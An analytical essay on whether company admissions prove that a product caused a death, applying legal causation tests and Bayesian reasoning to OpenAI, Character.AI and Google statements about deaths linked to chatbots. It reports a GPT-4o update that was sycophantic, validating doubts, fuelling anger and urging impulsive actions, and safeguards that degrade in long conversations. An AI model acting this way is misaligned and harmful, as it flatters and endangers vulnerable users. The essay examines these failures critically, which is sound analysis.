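# Does a company's admission of harm show that its product caused a death? Attribution, causation and standards of evidence

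## What has to be shown before a death can be blamed on a product?

Product causation is the question of whether something a company made or sold caused a particular injury or death. Regulators, coroners and courts all decide versions of this question, each under its own rules. Long before any of them decides, the public usually has two kinds of evidence, case reports and admissions. A case report describes one person who was harmed after using a product, with no comparison group. An admission is a company's statement, against its own interest, that some fact about its product or conduct is true.

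A company's admission may concern a flaw, an omission, a cause or legal liability, and news coverage often fails to distinguish between them. A company can admit that its product failed even when the product did not cause the death.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI published a post about improving its safeguards the same day, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A spokesperson then said that these safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*, is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that OpenAI had admitted causing the death. Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death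 Lawsuit* went further and presented ChatGPT's part in the suicide as a fact before any court had heard evidence. Three months later OpenAI's lawyers denied in a court filing that ChatGPT had caused the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). That denial doesn't contradict the company's earlier admission, whichever side is right about the death.

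Even a full hearing of the evidence can fail to show that an admitted failure caused a death. James O'Neill, an English prisoner, died of cancer of the esophagus in October 2013. The health trust responsible for his care admitted that a nurse should have referred him to a doctor that January, when he was coughing blood, and that doctors would then have diagnosed the cancer around mid-February instead of in July. His mother wanted the inquest jury to decide whether the delay had shortened his life. The coroner refused to put the question to the jury, and Leveson and Kerr (2016) agreed with that refusal in *Tainton v Preston and West Lancashire Coroner*. The cancer specialist's most helpful answer for the family rested on three assumptions that nobody could establish: that the cancer had not already spread too far by February, that O'Neill would have accepted chemotherapy, and that he would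 have tolerated it well enough to benefit.

The judges did fault the coroner on one point, saying that the official record should have set out the admitted failings and explained that the jury could not conclude that they had significantly shortened O'Neill's life. Coroners do not record admitted failings in a consistent way, as 5 Essex Chambers observed in *Making Effective Use of Admissions in Inquests* (2025), but the test for causation is settled.

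### Five questions

Blaming a death on a product takes an answer to each of these:

1. What happened?
2. Can the product cause this kind of harm in anyone?
3. Did it cause this harm in this person?
4. Was the product defective, or the company careless?
5. Does the law hold the company responsible?

The prison trust's admission answered the fourth question and left the third open. OpenAI's remark about long conversations bears on the fourth as well.

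An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a company sells an electric bicycle with power-assisted brakes. A 61-year-old rider with heart disease leaves the road at a bend near the bottom of a long descent and dies. A week later the company announces that the brake assistance can weaken after ten minutes of continuous use, and newspapers report that the company has admitted a brake fault after a rider's death.

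Investigators find from the bicycle's data log that the rider had been braking for fourteen minutes, that he squeezed the lever before the bend, and that the brake assistance was down to half strength. In bench tests, half-strength assistance lengthens the stopping distance enough to cause crashes. An engineer then works out the rider's speed and finds that he would have left the road even with perfect brakes. The fault therefore did not cause his death, although it could kill other riders. The company may still have been careless, for instance by ignoring thirty complaints from test riders, but its carelessness made no difference to this death.

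If the rider had instead been going slowly enough for full braking to keep him on the road, the weak brakes would have caused his death. That would still leave open whether anyone was at fault, because the company might have fitted the best brakes anyone could build at the time and printed the ten-minute limit on the handlebar.

Or suppose the company was careless and the brakes were weak, but a driver deliberately rammed the rider as he struggled to slow down. A court could find that better brakes would have let him get out of the way in time and still hold only the driver responsible.

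### Can it, and did it?

Lawyers and scientists call the second question general causation and the third specific causation. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter written for American judges, says that epidemiology addresses general causation, because it measures how much more often a disease occurs among people exposed to something but does not by itself show why one of them fell ill.

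A test bench is enough to show that a brake fault can cause crashes. It is harder to show that a substance can cause harm. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) explains that toxicologists can control the dose exactly but work mostly with animals and cells. Epidemiologists study people but can usually only observe them, because it is unethical to give people a suspected poison to see what happens. The exception is the randomized trial of a drug whose likely benefits outweigh its risks. All of these studies make comparisons, which a case report cannot do. Comparison matters because if a million people use a product, some of them will die the following week even if the product is harmless.

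Evidence that a product can cause a harm does not by itself show that it caused that harm in a particular person. Asbestos, for example, is a well-established cause of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. In *Wandsworth Borough Council, R (on the application of) v HM Senior Coroner*, a London council challenged a coroner's finding that one of its tenants had developed mesothelioma from asbestos in her home. The issue was whether this was probable or merely possible. Proof that a product caused a particular person's death, however, does show that the product can cause death.

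### Deaths with several causes

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. Almost every death has many such causes, and the presence of one does not make another less of a cause. In *Burrage v. United States*, Scalia (2014), writing for the US Supreme Court, gave the example of someone poisoning a man already weakened by several diseases. The poison is a but-for cause of his death, even though the diseases played a part, if he would have lived without the poison.

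A prior illness therefore does not by itself clear a product. If heart disease slowed the cyclist's reactions by half a second, and he would have made the bend with either quicker reactions or stronger brakes, then the disease and the brakes are both but-for causes. In negligence cases, California judges can instruct juries that a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor in the harm cannot escape responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor (Judicial Council of California, 2026). To clear the product, the evidence would have to show that the illness would have killed the same person at the same time anyway.

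Illness and other hazards make a but-for cause harder to prove, as *Burrage* shows. Marcus Burrage sold heroin to Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user who died within a day with several other drugs in his body. Two experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death. Neither could say that Banka would have lived without it, although one thought his death would have been far less likely. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough. The jury convicted Burrage, and he received the 20-year minimum sentence that applies when death "results from" the drug. The Supreme Court reversed that conviction because the statute's words required a but-for cause. Justice Scalia asked whether, if raising the odds were enough, a drug would have to make death 50 percent more likely, or 15, or five. An expert who says that a product "contributed" to a death may not mean that the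 person would have lived without it.

Many US courts use a differently worded test, asking juries whether the conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning that it contributed more than trivially. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), it need not be the only cause. This test is usually no looser than the but-for test, because conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The notes to the instruction cite a lawsuit against General Motors in which the company argued that the crash would have broken the driver's ankles whether or not the car was defective. California's highest court held that the jury instructions should have spelled out that argument.

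The but-for and substantial-factor tests give different results when two forces act at once and each is enough to cause the death. If one attacker stabs a man fatally at the moment another shoots him fatally, neither is a but-for cause, because he would have died of the other wound. A pure but-for test would absurdly excuse both attackers, while the substantial-factor test treats both as causes. Whether a case is civil or criminal does not determine which test applies. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 240. Causation* (2006) gives the substantial-factor test to criminal juries too.

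Causation in fact does not settle responsibility. Causes run back indefinitely (the bicycle's inventor is a but-for cause of the crash), so courts add limits that are openly matters of policy. One is the superseding cause, a later act, such as a suicide or a crime, that the law treats as cutting off an earlier party's responsibility. The driver's ramming may qualify. A court that finds a superseding cause has decided that someone else should answer for the result, which does not mean the product was harmless. Lawsuits over chatbots raise this problem too. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects the negligence claims to depend on causation and notes an earlier problem, that courts may not regard a chatbot as a "product" at all.

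### Standards of proof

Leveson and Kerr distinguished how much the conduct must have contributed to the death from how sure the decision-maker must be that it did. At an inquest, the conduct must have contributed more than trivially, and the jury must find this more likely than not. The required contribution is roughly the same across forums, but the required certainty varies a great deal.

Safety warnings require the least evidence, something close to a reasonable suspicion. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling*, which covers older prescription drugs in the United States, requires a manufacturer to add a warning as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of an association" between the drug and a serious hazard, even if nobody has proved causation. The FDA (2008), the US drug regulator, cites the same standard in a separate labeling rule.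 Such a warning is also a weaker claim than a verdict, because it means only that the drug and the harm seem to be associated, not that the drug caused a particular death.

In civil courts, the person suing must show that their claim is more likely than not to be true. This standard is called the balance of probabilities, or a preponderance of the evidence in the United States. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the company wins. Inquests in England and Wales use the same standard. Whether it applied to suicide and unlawful killing was disputed for years, until the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Maughan*, by three votes to two, that it did (Jones, *Case Comment*, 2020). The ruling lowered the standard of proof for unlawful killing, for which the Court of Appeal had required the criminal standard (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2020).

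American law has an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, for matters such as fraud or committing someone to a mental hospital. Criminal courts require the highest standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, which the US Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970) held to be a constitutional requirement.

Standards of proof differ because the consequences of a wrong decision differ. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court described a standard of proof as a way of dividing the risk of error between the two sides. The parties share that risk about equally in an ordinary dispute over money, but society takes on nearly all of it in a criminal trial because, as Justice Harlan put it in *Winship*, convicting an innocent man is far worse than letting a guilty one go.

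A little arithmetic makes the logic plain, though no court actually calculates this way. Let $p$ be the probability that the product caused the death, $A$ the cost of blaming it wrongly and $B$ the cost of clearing it wrongly. Blaming the product carries an expected cost of $(1-p)A$, and clearing it an expected cost of $pB$. Blame is the cheaper course when

$$p > \frac{A}{A+B}.$$

If wrongly blaming a product is as bad as wrongly clearing it, the probability required to blame it is one half, which is the civil standard. If wrongly blaming it is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90 percent. A warning can be justified at a lower probability, because a late warning can lead to deaths, while an unnecessary one may frighten some patients off a useful drug. If a late warning is ten times as bad as an unnecessary one, the threshold drops to about 9 percent.

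Suppose the evidence makes it 70 percent likely that full-strength brakes would have saved the cyclist. A safety regulator working to the drug-warning standard would already have issued a warning on much weaker evidence. A civil jury should find that the brakes caused his death, and a criminal jury should acquit. These decisions are consistent because each requires a different strength of evidence. It is less certain how sharply real jurors distinguish between the standards. In *Addington*, the US Supreme Court conceded that it knew of no directly relevant studies.

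Members of the public have no fixed standard of proof, and no judge instructs them on one. California jurors are told at the start of a trial to avoid all news coverage of the case, ignore public opinion and form no view until they have heard all the evidence. Most other people rely on the coverage as their evidence, and it tends to reach them one side at a time. How much proof they need also depends on what they are deciding. A parent who takes a product away from a child on a 10 percent suspicion loses little if the suspicion is wrong. If the same parent announces online that the company killed someone, a mistake would harm other people, and a 10 percent suspicion is far too weak to justify the claim.

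## What have AI companies admitted about deaths linked to their chatbots?

AI companies have expressed sympathy over the deaths of people who used their chatbots, described flaws in the chatbots, estimated how many users are in distress and, after a mass shooting, apologized for not calling the police. OpenAI made most of these statements. The others came from Google and from Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to customizable characters. No company conceded in these statements that its chatbot had caused a death or that it was legally liable for one.

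The first condolences came from Character.AI, which posted on X on October 23, 2024, that it was "heartbroken by the tragic loss of one of our users". The user was a 14-year-old boy whose family had sued the company over his suicide. The post linked to a list of new safety features, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. Character.AI did not discuss what its chatbot had said to the boy.

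### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's first admission was of a product flaw that it did not connect to any death. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, so they changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

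In its brief first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote "We fell short" and acknowledged that sycophantic conversations can "cause distress". VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates the explanation to April 29.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers that score well. The update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check. The resulting model tended toward "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and OpenAI accepted that such behavior raises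 safety concerns, including about mental health.

OpenAI also admitted that launching the update was "the wrong call". Some expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because its other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A lawyer could use this account to argue that OpenAI was careless, since the company received a warning and set it aside. But the faulty version was in use for less than a week, and OpenAI did not say whether it had harmed anyone.

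### The statements of August 2025

On August 4, OpenAI extended its admission beyond the withdrawn update. It wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that in rare instances GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", but it gave no figure.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) appeared on August 26, the day Adam Raine's parents sued. The company said it had planned to publish more after its next major update, but did so sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. It named nobody in the post. In a separate statement, reported by Fortune (2025), it said it was "deeply saddened by Mr. Raine's passing".

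The post is the most specific account of a safety flaw that OpenAI gave that year. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might give a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also admitted that its classifier, the software that screens replies, had sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were and let through material it should have blocked. It added that when someone who has gone two nights without sleep says they are invincible, ChatGPT might miss the danger and, by responding with curiosity, "could subtly reinforce" the belief.

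OpenAI mentioned the tragedies and the flaws in the same post but did not say that they were connected, though a reader may well suspect it. It also did not identify any conversation in which a safeguard had failed.

### Did OpenAI "finally admit" causing psychiatric harm?

Also on August 26, Psychiatric Times, a trade publication for psychiatrists, ran an article under a much stronger headline, *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025). The headline matches the article, which opens with the news that OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT "is harming vulnerable users".

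The main evidence is a quotation in Psychiatric Times, in which OpenAI "openly admits" that its chatbot is "too agreeable" and is "not recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". The quotation joins two separate passages from OpenAI's August 4 post. OpenAI used "too agreeable" to describe its spring update, and said in the next sentence that it had withdrawn that update. The phrase about delusion comes from a later list of planned improvements, where OpenAI wrote "fell short in recognizing" and added that such cases were rare. Psychiatric Times changed the quoted wording and left out both the withdrawal and the rarity. It also put both passages in the present tense, which made the problems sound like ongoing traits of the product.

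Even an exact quotation would not have supported the headline. A doctor who fails to notice a patient's delusion has not caused it. The failure may let the delusion get worse, but someone would have to show that it did. The article also quotes OpenAI's promise to study how ChatGPT "might affect people emotionally", which is a research plan.

Psychiatric Times could have found better support in OpenAI's April post, which it did not cite. In that post, OpenAI conceded general causation by writing that sycophantic conversations can cause distress, but distress is much milder than psychiatric illness. The headline's claim about ChatGPT may still be true, but proving it would take evidence other than OpenAI's August 4 post.

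### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025, estimates that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that about 0.07 percent show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". Psychiatric Times had put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 700 million that August. At that size, the estimates come to about one million and half a million people a week.

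The figures cover people who seem to be in distress while using ChatGPT, whatever the reason. OpenAI introduced the figures by saying that emotional distress exists in every human society.

OpenAI called the estimates initial and warned that they might change materially. Software that looks for something rare will also flag people who don't have it. Suppose that 10 users in every 10,000 are in crisis, and that the software finds all ten but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It would then report about 20 users in 10,000, twice the real number. Missing people who are in crisis would make the estimate too low, and OpenAI's post doesn't include the error rates needed to tell which mistake has the larger effect.

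The post also compared an earlier version of GPT-5 with its replacement. On more than a thousand difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the earlier version behaved as OpenAI wanted 77 percent of the time and the replacement did so 91 percent of the time. On a similar set about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, the scores were 27 percent and 92 percent. OpenAI chose conversations in which the models were likely to fail, so the scores don't show how often either version failed in ordinary use. What counts as a failure is also partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians who rated the models' answers agreed with one another between 71 and 77 percent of the time.

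Two days later Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it cited news reports and regulators' questions about how such chats might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families suing the company, took the change as an admission. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, he said that in 30 years of litigation he had not seen another company "take responsibility in this manner". Character.AI itself acknowledged only that people were asking questions, and its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, denied that the change was a response to specific safety concerns.

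### The denial in court

OpenAI's lawyers wrote on November 25, 2025, that Adam Raine's death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT". They pointed to signs of risk from before he used ChatGPT and said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, Bloomberg Law reported. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI offered the family its "deepest sympathies" and argued that their complaint had quoted his chats selectively.

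The denial is compatible with the August post because the post was about how safeguards behave across many conversations and the denial is about one person. If the safeguards weakened in Raine's chats and he would otherwise have lived, the denial is wrong, but the post is still accurate. The two documents don't show whether that happened.

However, the August post weakens one of the arguments in the court filing. In it, OpenAI described conversations in which ChatGPT recommends a hotline early on and gives an unsafe answer much later. A chatbot could refer someone to help 100 times and still fail in that way, so the number of referrals matters less than what else it said. The transcripts could show what else ChatGPT said. OpenAI gave them to the court under seal, and by mid-December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

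In the filing, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT had "caused or contributed to" the harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT’s responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen’s suicide*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* reports that they said he had broken several of the company's rules, including a ban on using ChatGPT without a parent's permission. Defendants often argue in the alternative. Here the lawyers' main position is that ChatGPT did not cause the death, and their fallback is that if its use did contribute, the fault lay with the user. Read alone, the fallback could pass for an admission that using ChatGPT played a part in his death.

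OpenAI noted that, as a defendant, it had to respond to the family's allegations. It had no such obligation in its August post, where it could describe a flaw without taking a position on what caused a death.

### Settlements and Google's statement

In January 2026, Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle five lawsuits brought by families in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas. Google was a defendant in the Florida case and now employs both founders. The terms were not public when Duffy reported the agreement in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The filings contain no admission of liability, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). Character.AI and the families' lawyers then praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety in a joint statement, but did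 not mention what had caused any of the deaths.

A court combined a number of the ongoing cases against OpenAI into a single California proceeding. Afterward, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 27, 2026), the company asked the public to "reserve judgment". It expressed sympathy for everyone affected but conceded nothing about the claims.

Google faced a wrongful-death suit in March over Jonathan Gavalas, a user of its Gemini chatbot. In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google offered sympathy and wrote that its models generally do well in such conversations but that "unfortunately AI models are not perfect". Fortune (2026) reported that the family's lawyer attacked that remark. Google admitted very little with it, since it identifies no flaw and would be true of any AI model. Google gave specifics only where they helped its case, writing that Gemini had told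 Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

### What Altman apologized for

The only outright apology concerned people killed by another person. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

OpenAI first defended that decision. In a letter to Canada's AI minister dated February 26, the company's head of global policy wrote that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the account, which its rules then required for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that OpenAI had since loosened those rules and would report the account if it found it today. She also disclosed that the suspect had opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company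 found this account only after the suspect's name became public.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized two months later in a letter dated April 23, which Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) printed in full the next day. Most of the letter expresses condolences. Altman wrote that he had spoken to the mayor and the province's premier, David Eby, and that they had agreed a public apology was needed but wanted to give the town time to grieve. He apologized in one sentence, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement to the account" that OpenAI had banned in June. He added that an apology was necessary "to recognize the harm and irreversible loss your community has suffered", and he promised to work with governments to prevent another such tragedy.

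Altman did not mention ChatGPT's replies to the suspect or the second account. He did not say that reviewers had broken the company's rules, or that a call to the police in June would have prevented a shooting the following February. O'Leary therefore admitted more of the facts in the letter to the minister than Altman did in the apology. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to add anything to Altman's letter, and Eby called it necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*.

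OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published five days after the date on Altman's letter, describes how the company detects violent users. It does not mention Tumbler Ridge or admit any particular failure. In May, OpenAI reported that its default model had become better at responding safely when signs of danger build up gradually, by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent in cases of harm to others. Families have continued to sue. On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. No court has yet tested these allegations.

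### The statements compared

| Date | Company | Statement | What it conceded | That its chatbot caused a death? | Legal liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 23, 2024 | Character.AI | Condolences on X | Sympathy only | No | No |
| Apr 29 and May 2, 2025 | OpenAI | Posts on the GPT-4o update | Product flaw; a mistaken launch | No | No |
| Aug 4, 2025 | OpenAI | Post on missed signs of delusion | Product flaw | No | No |
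| Aug 26, 2025 | OpenAI | Post on long conversations; condolences | Sympathy; product flaw | No | No |
| Oct 27, 2025 | OpenAI | Estimates of users in crisis | How common distress is; product flaw | No | No |
| Oct 29, 2025 | Character.AI | Limits on under-18s | Nothing beyond open questions | No | No |
| Nov 25, 2025 | OpenAI | Court filing and blog post | Sympathy only | Denied | Denied |
| Jan 2026 | Character.AI and Google | Settlements | Nothing | No | No |
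| Feb 26, 2026 | OpenAI | Letter to Canada's AI minister | Sympathy; failure to catch a second account | No | No |
| Feb 27, 2026 | OpenAI | Update on lawsuits | Sympathy only | No | No |
| Mar 2026 | Google | Statement on the Gavalas suit | Sympathy; imperfection in general | No | No |
| Apr 23, 2026 | OpenAI | Altman's letter | Sympathy; failure to act | No | No |
| Apr 28, 2026 | OpenAI | Post on violence safeguards | Nothing | No | No |

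Taken together, the statements are not an admission of causation either. OpenAI has said that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and that perhaps a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning. It would be surprising if the safeguards had never weakened in a conversation with one of those users. But OpenAI has not said how often this happens or what happened to the people involved, and it has not named anyone who died as a result.

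Altman's letter comes closest to accepting blame. To admit liability, he would also have had to accept that OpenAI had a legal duty to call the police and that the call would have saved lives. Companies being sued have strong reasons not to concede these points, so the lack of an admission is weak evidence that their chatbots are harmless.

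## How much should an admission change an outsider's mind?

An admission can be strong evidence for one claim about a product and almost no evidence for another. Its strength depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the admission if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a company is ten times as likely to admit a fault that exists as one that doesn't, the ratio is 10. If it would make the same statement either way, the ratio is 1 and the statement gives an outsider no reason to change their mind.

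Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when the probabilities are written as odds:

$$\text{odds after the admission} = \text{odds before it} \times \frac{P(\text{admission} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{admission} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Odds of $a$ to $b$ correspond to a probability of $a/(a+b)$, so odds of 1 to 4 are a probability of 20 percent.

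### One admission, three claims

Suppose a company admits that a safeguard failed in its chatbot's conversations with a user who later died. All the numbers here are invented. Before the admission, an outsider thought there was a 20 percent chance that the safeguard had failed and, separately, a 20 percent chance that the product raises the death rate among its users. The outsider also thought that if the safeguard had failed, there was a 20 percent chance that the failure caused this user's death.

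| Claim | Probability before | Odds before | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard failed | 20% | 1 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 4 | 71% |
| The failure cost this user's life | 4% | 1 to 24 | 4 | 4 to 24 | 14% |
| The product raises the death rate | 20% | 1 to 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 4 | 27% |

The company's admission makes the failure probable but leaves the other two claims improbable. The ratio for the death rate is low because the admission is only evidence that the safeguard failed, and a safeguard can fail in a product that makes nobody worse. A chatbot that doesn't offer a hotline number has missed a chance to help, but the user might not have been offered the number without the chatbot either.

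Suppose the company would admit to a failure 40 percent of the time if it happened and, through error or pressure, 4 percent of the time if it didn't. Suppose also that the failure had a 31 percent chance of happening if the product raises the death rate and a 17 percent chance if it doesn't. The probability of an admission is then about 15 percent if the product raises the death rate and 10 percent if it doesn't, which gives the ratio of 1.5. Even conclusive proof of the failure would increase the probability that the product raises the death rate only from about 20 percent to 31 percent. To learn much more, an outsider needs a different kind of evidence, such as a comparison of users with similar people who don't use the product.

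An outsider can multiply likelihood ratios only when each new piece of evidence adds information to the earlier ones. A company that repeats an admission in a blog post, a press statement and a letter has supplied one piece of evidence. An outsider who multiplied by 1.5 for each of the three would end up at 46 percent instead of 27.

### When a statement against interest is credible

People tend to believe statements that hurt the speaker. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary et al., 2025), a review of research on false confessions, calls this tendency reasonable and notes that observers believe a suspect's admissions far more readily than denials. The same reasoning applies to companies, which seldom make false admissions because doing so brings lawsuits and bad press without any benefit.

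A denial does a company much less damage than an admission, so it is weaker evidence. If a company would deny causing a death 99 percent of the time when it was innocent and 95 percent of the time when it was not, its denial should lower an outsider's estimate that it caused the death from 20 percent to about 19. OpenAI's denial in the Raine case deserves about that much weight, apart from any evidence its lawyers produce.

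However, a company loses little by admitting a fault that is about to become public anyway. The admission is probably still true, since it would be foolish to invent a fault just before an investigation, but the company can tailor it to what others are about to learn. Its silence about everything else should therefore not reassure an outsider. This may apply to OpenAI's post about long conversations, published the day the Raine family sued.

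A company may also admit a small fault to draw attention away from a larger one. For example, a company that was warned about a problem before launch might say only that it should have tested for it, which is less damaging to admit.

Pressure from a government raises the opposite worry, that the speaker will concede something false. Police interrogation is the extreme case. Kassin and colleagues report that 13 percent of the people in an American registry of more than 3,600 exonerations had confessed to crimes they did not commit. That is a share of known wrongful convictions, so it doesn't show what share of confessions are false. A company with a legal department can resist pressure much better than a frightened teenager can, but it might still accept an official's account of events to keep a license or end an inquiry. The worry hardly applies to Sam Altman's apology to Tumbler Ridge, which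 followed talks with British Columbia's premier, because OpenAI had already disclosed the fact he apologized for.

The speaker may also not know whether the admission is true. A company can read its own logs, and it knows who approved a launch and what the testers said, so its admissions on those matters are about as strong as evidence gets. But to find out whether its product raises the death rate, it would have to learn which users had died and how often comparable non-users die, and chat logs contain neither. OpenAI's estimate of how many users may be planning suicide, for example, has no comparison group. If an executive announced that chatbots cause suicides, or that they prevent them, the right response would be to ask how the executive knew. The executive might have a good answer, because a company can give different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results,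 which outsiders usually can't do.

### What silence means

Often a company says nothing. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately modeled how buyers should interpret silence from a seller who can hide facts but can't lie about them. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) concluded that buyers will expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavorable to the product.

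Suppose five companies have each measured how often their safeguards fail in long conversations, and the true rates are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent. If none of them publishes its rate, the public assumes the average, 3 percent, for each, so the companies at 1 and 2 percent gain by publishing. Once they do, the public assumes an average of 4 percent for the other three, so the company at 3 percent gains by publishing too, and then so does the company at 4 percent. Only the company at 5 percent stays silent, and the public can infer that its rate is the highest.

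The argument depends on the public knowing that the companies have the figures. Suppose instead that half of all companies never ran the test, and nobody can tell which. The companies that know their rate is 4 or 5 percent, a fifth of the total, can now hide among those that know nothing. The average failure rate of a silent company is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 4.5}{0.7} \approx 3.4 \text{ percent},$$

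which is only slightly worse than the overall average. This also gives a company a reason not to run the test.

*How to tell the crisis*, a study of how firms disclose their own violations, notes that organizations often hesitate to disclose them, or stay silent, because they fear social and legal consequences. OpenAI may well have figures on how often its safeguards weaken in long conversations, so its silence about them counts against it a little, but its lawyers would probably advise silence whether the figures were good or bad.

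Real audiences seem to read too little into silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The informed players predicted these reactions accurately on average, and how much they withheld was strongly related to their predictions. In an earlier version of the paper, Jin and colleagues blamed this failure of inference for how little businesses volunteer about their products' quality. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, advised policymakers to help customers understand what silence means.

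### Apologies in experiments

An apology can make people trust the speaker more, so it isn't always entirely against the speaker's interest. In the best-known experiments on this, reported in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed 200 students a video of a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologized and accepted responsibility or denied the charge and blamed office politics. The students rated her integrity on a seven-point scale.

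| Accusation | Integrity rating if she apologized | Integrity rating if she denied it |
|---|---|---|
| She did not know the rules | 5.32 | 4.27 |
| She did it on purpose | 2.73 | 4.39 |

Apologizing helped the accused woman when the charge was incompetence and hurt her when it was dishonesty. Kim and colleagues explain that people expect even competent workers to make occasional mistakes, but think only a dishonest person would cheat. People therefore take an apology for cheating as proof of dishonesty, and a promise to reform does little to offset that.

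In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling on whether the job candidate was guilty. When the ruling went against her over an honest mistake, students rated her integrity 2.62 if she had denied the mistake and 4.60 if she had apologized. When she had cheated, they rated her integrity about the same whether she had lied about it (2.72) or admitted it (2.63), but they were much less willing to hire her if she had lied.

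A company reading these results would describe its failures as mistakes. OpenAI described the GPT-4o launch that way, and its account may be accurate. But admitting incompetence harms a company less than it appears to, so an outsider should give such an admission a lower likelihood ratio than a confession of bad faith. Kim and colleagues point out that the tax return was the same in every version of the story.

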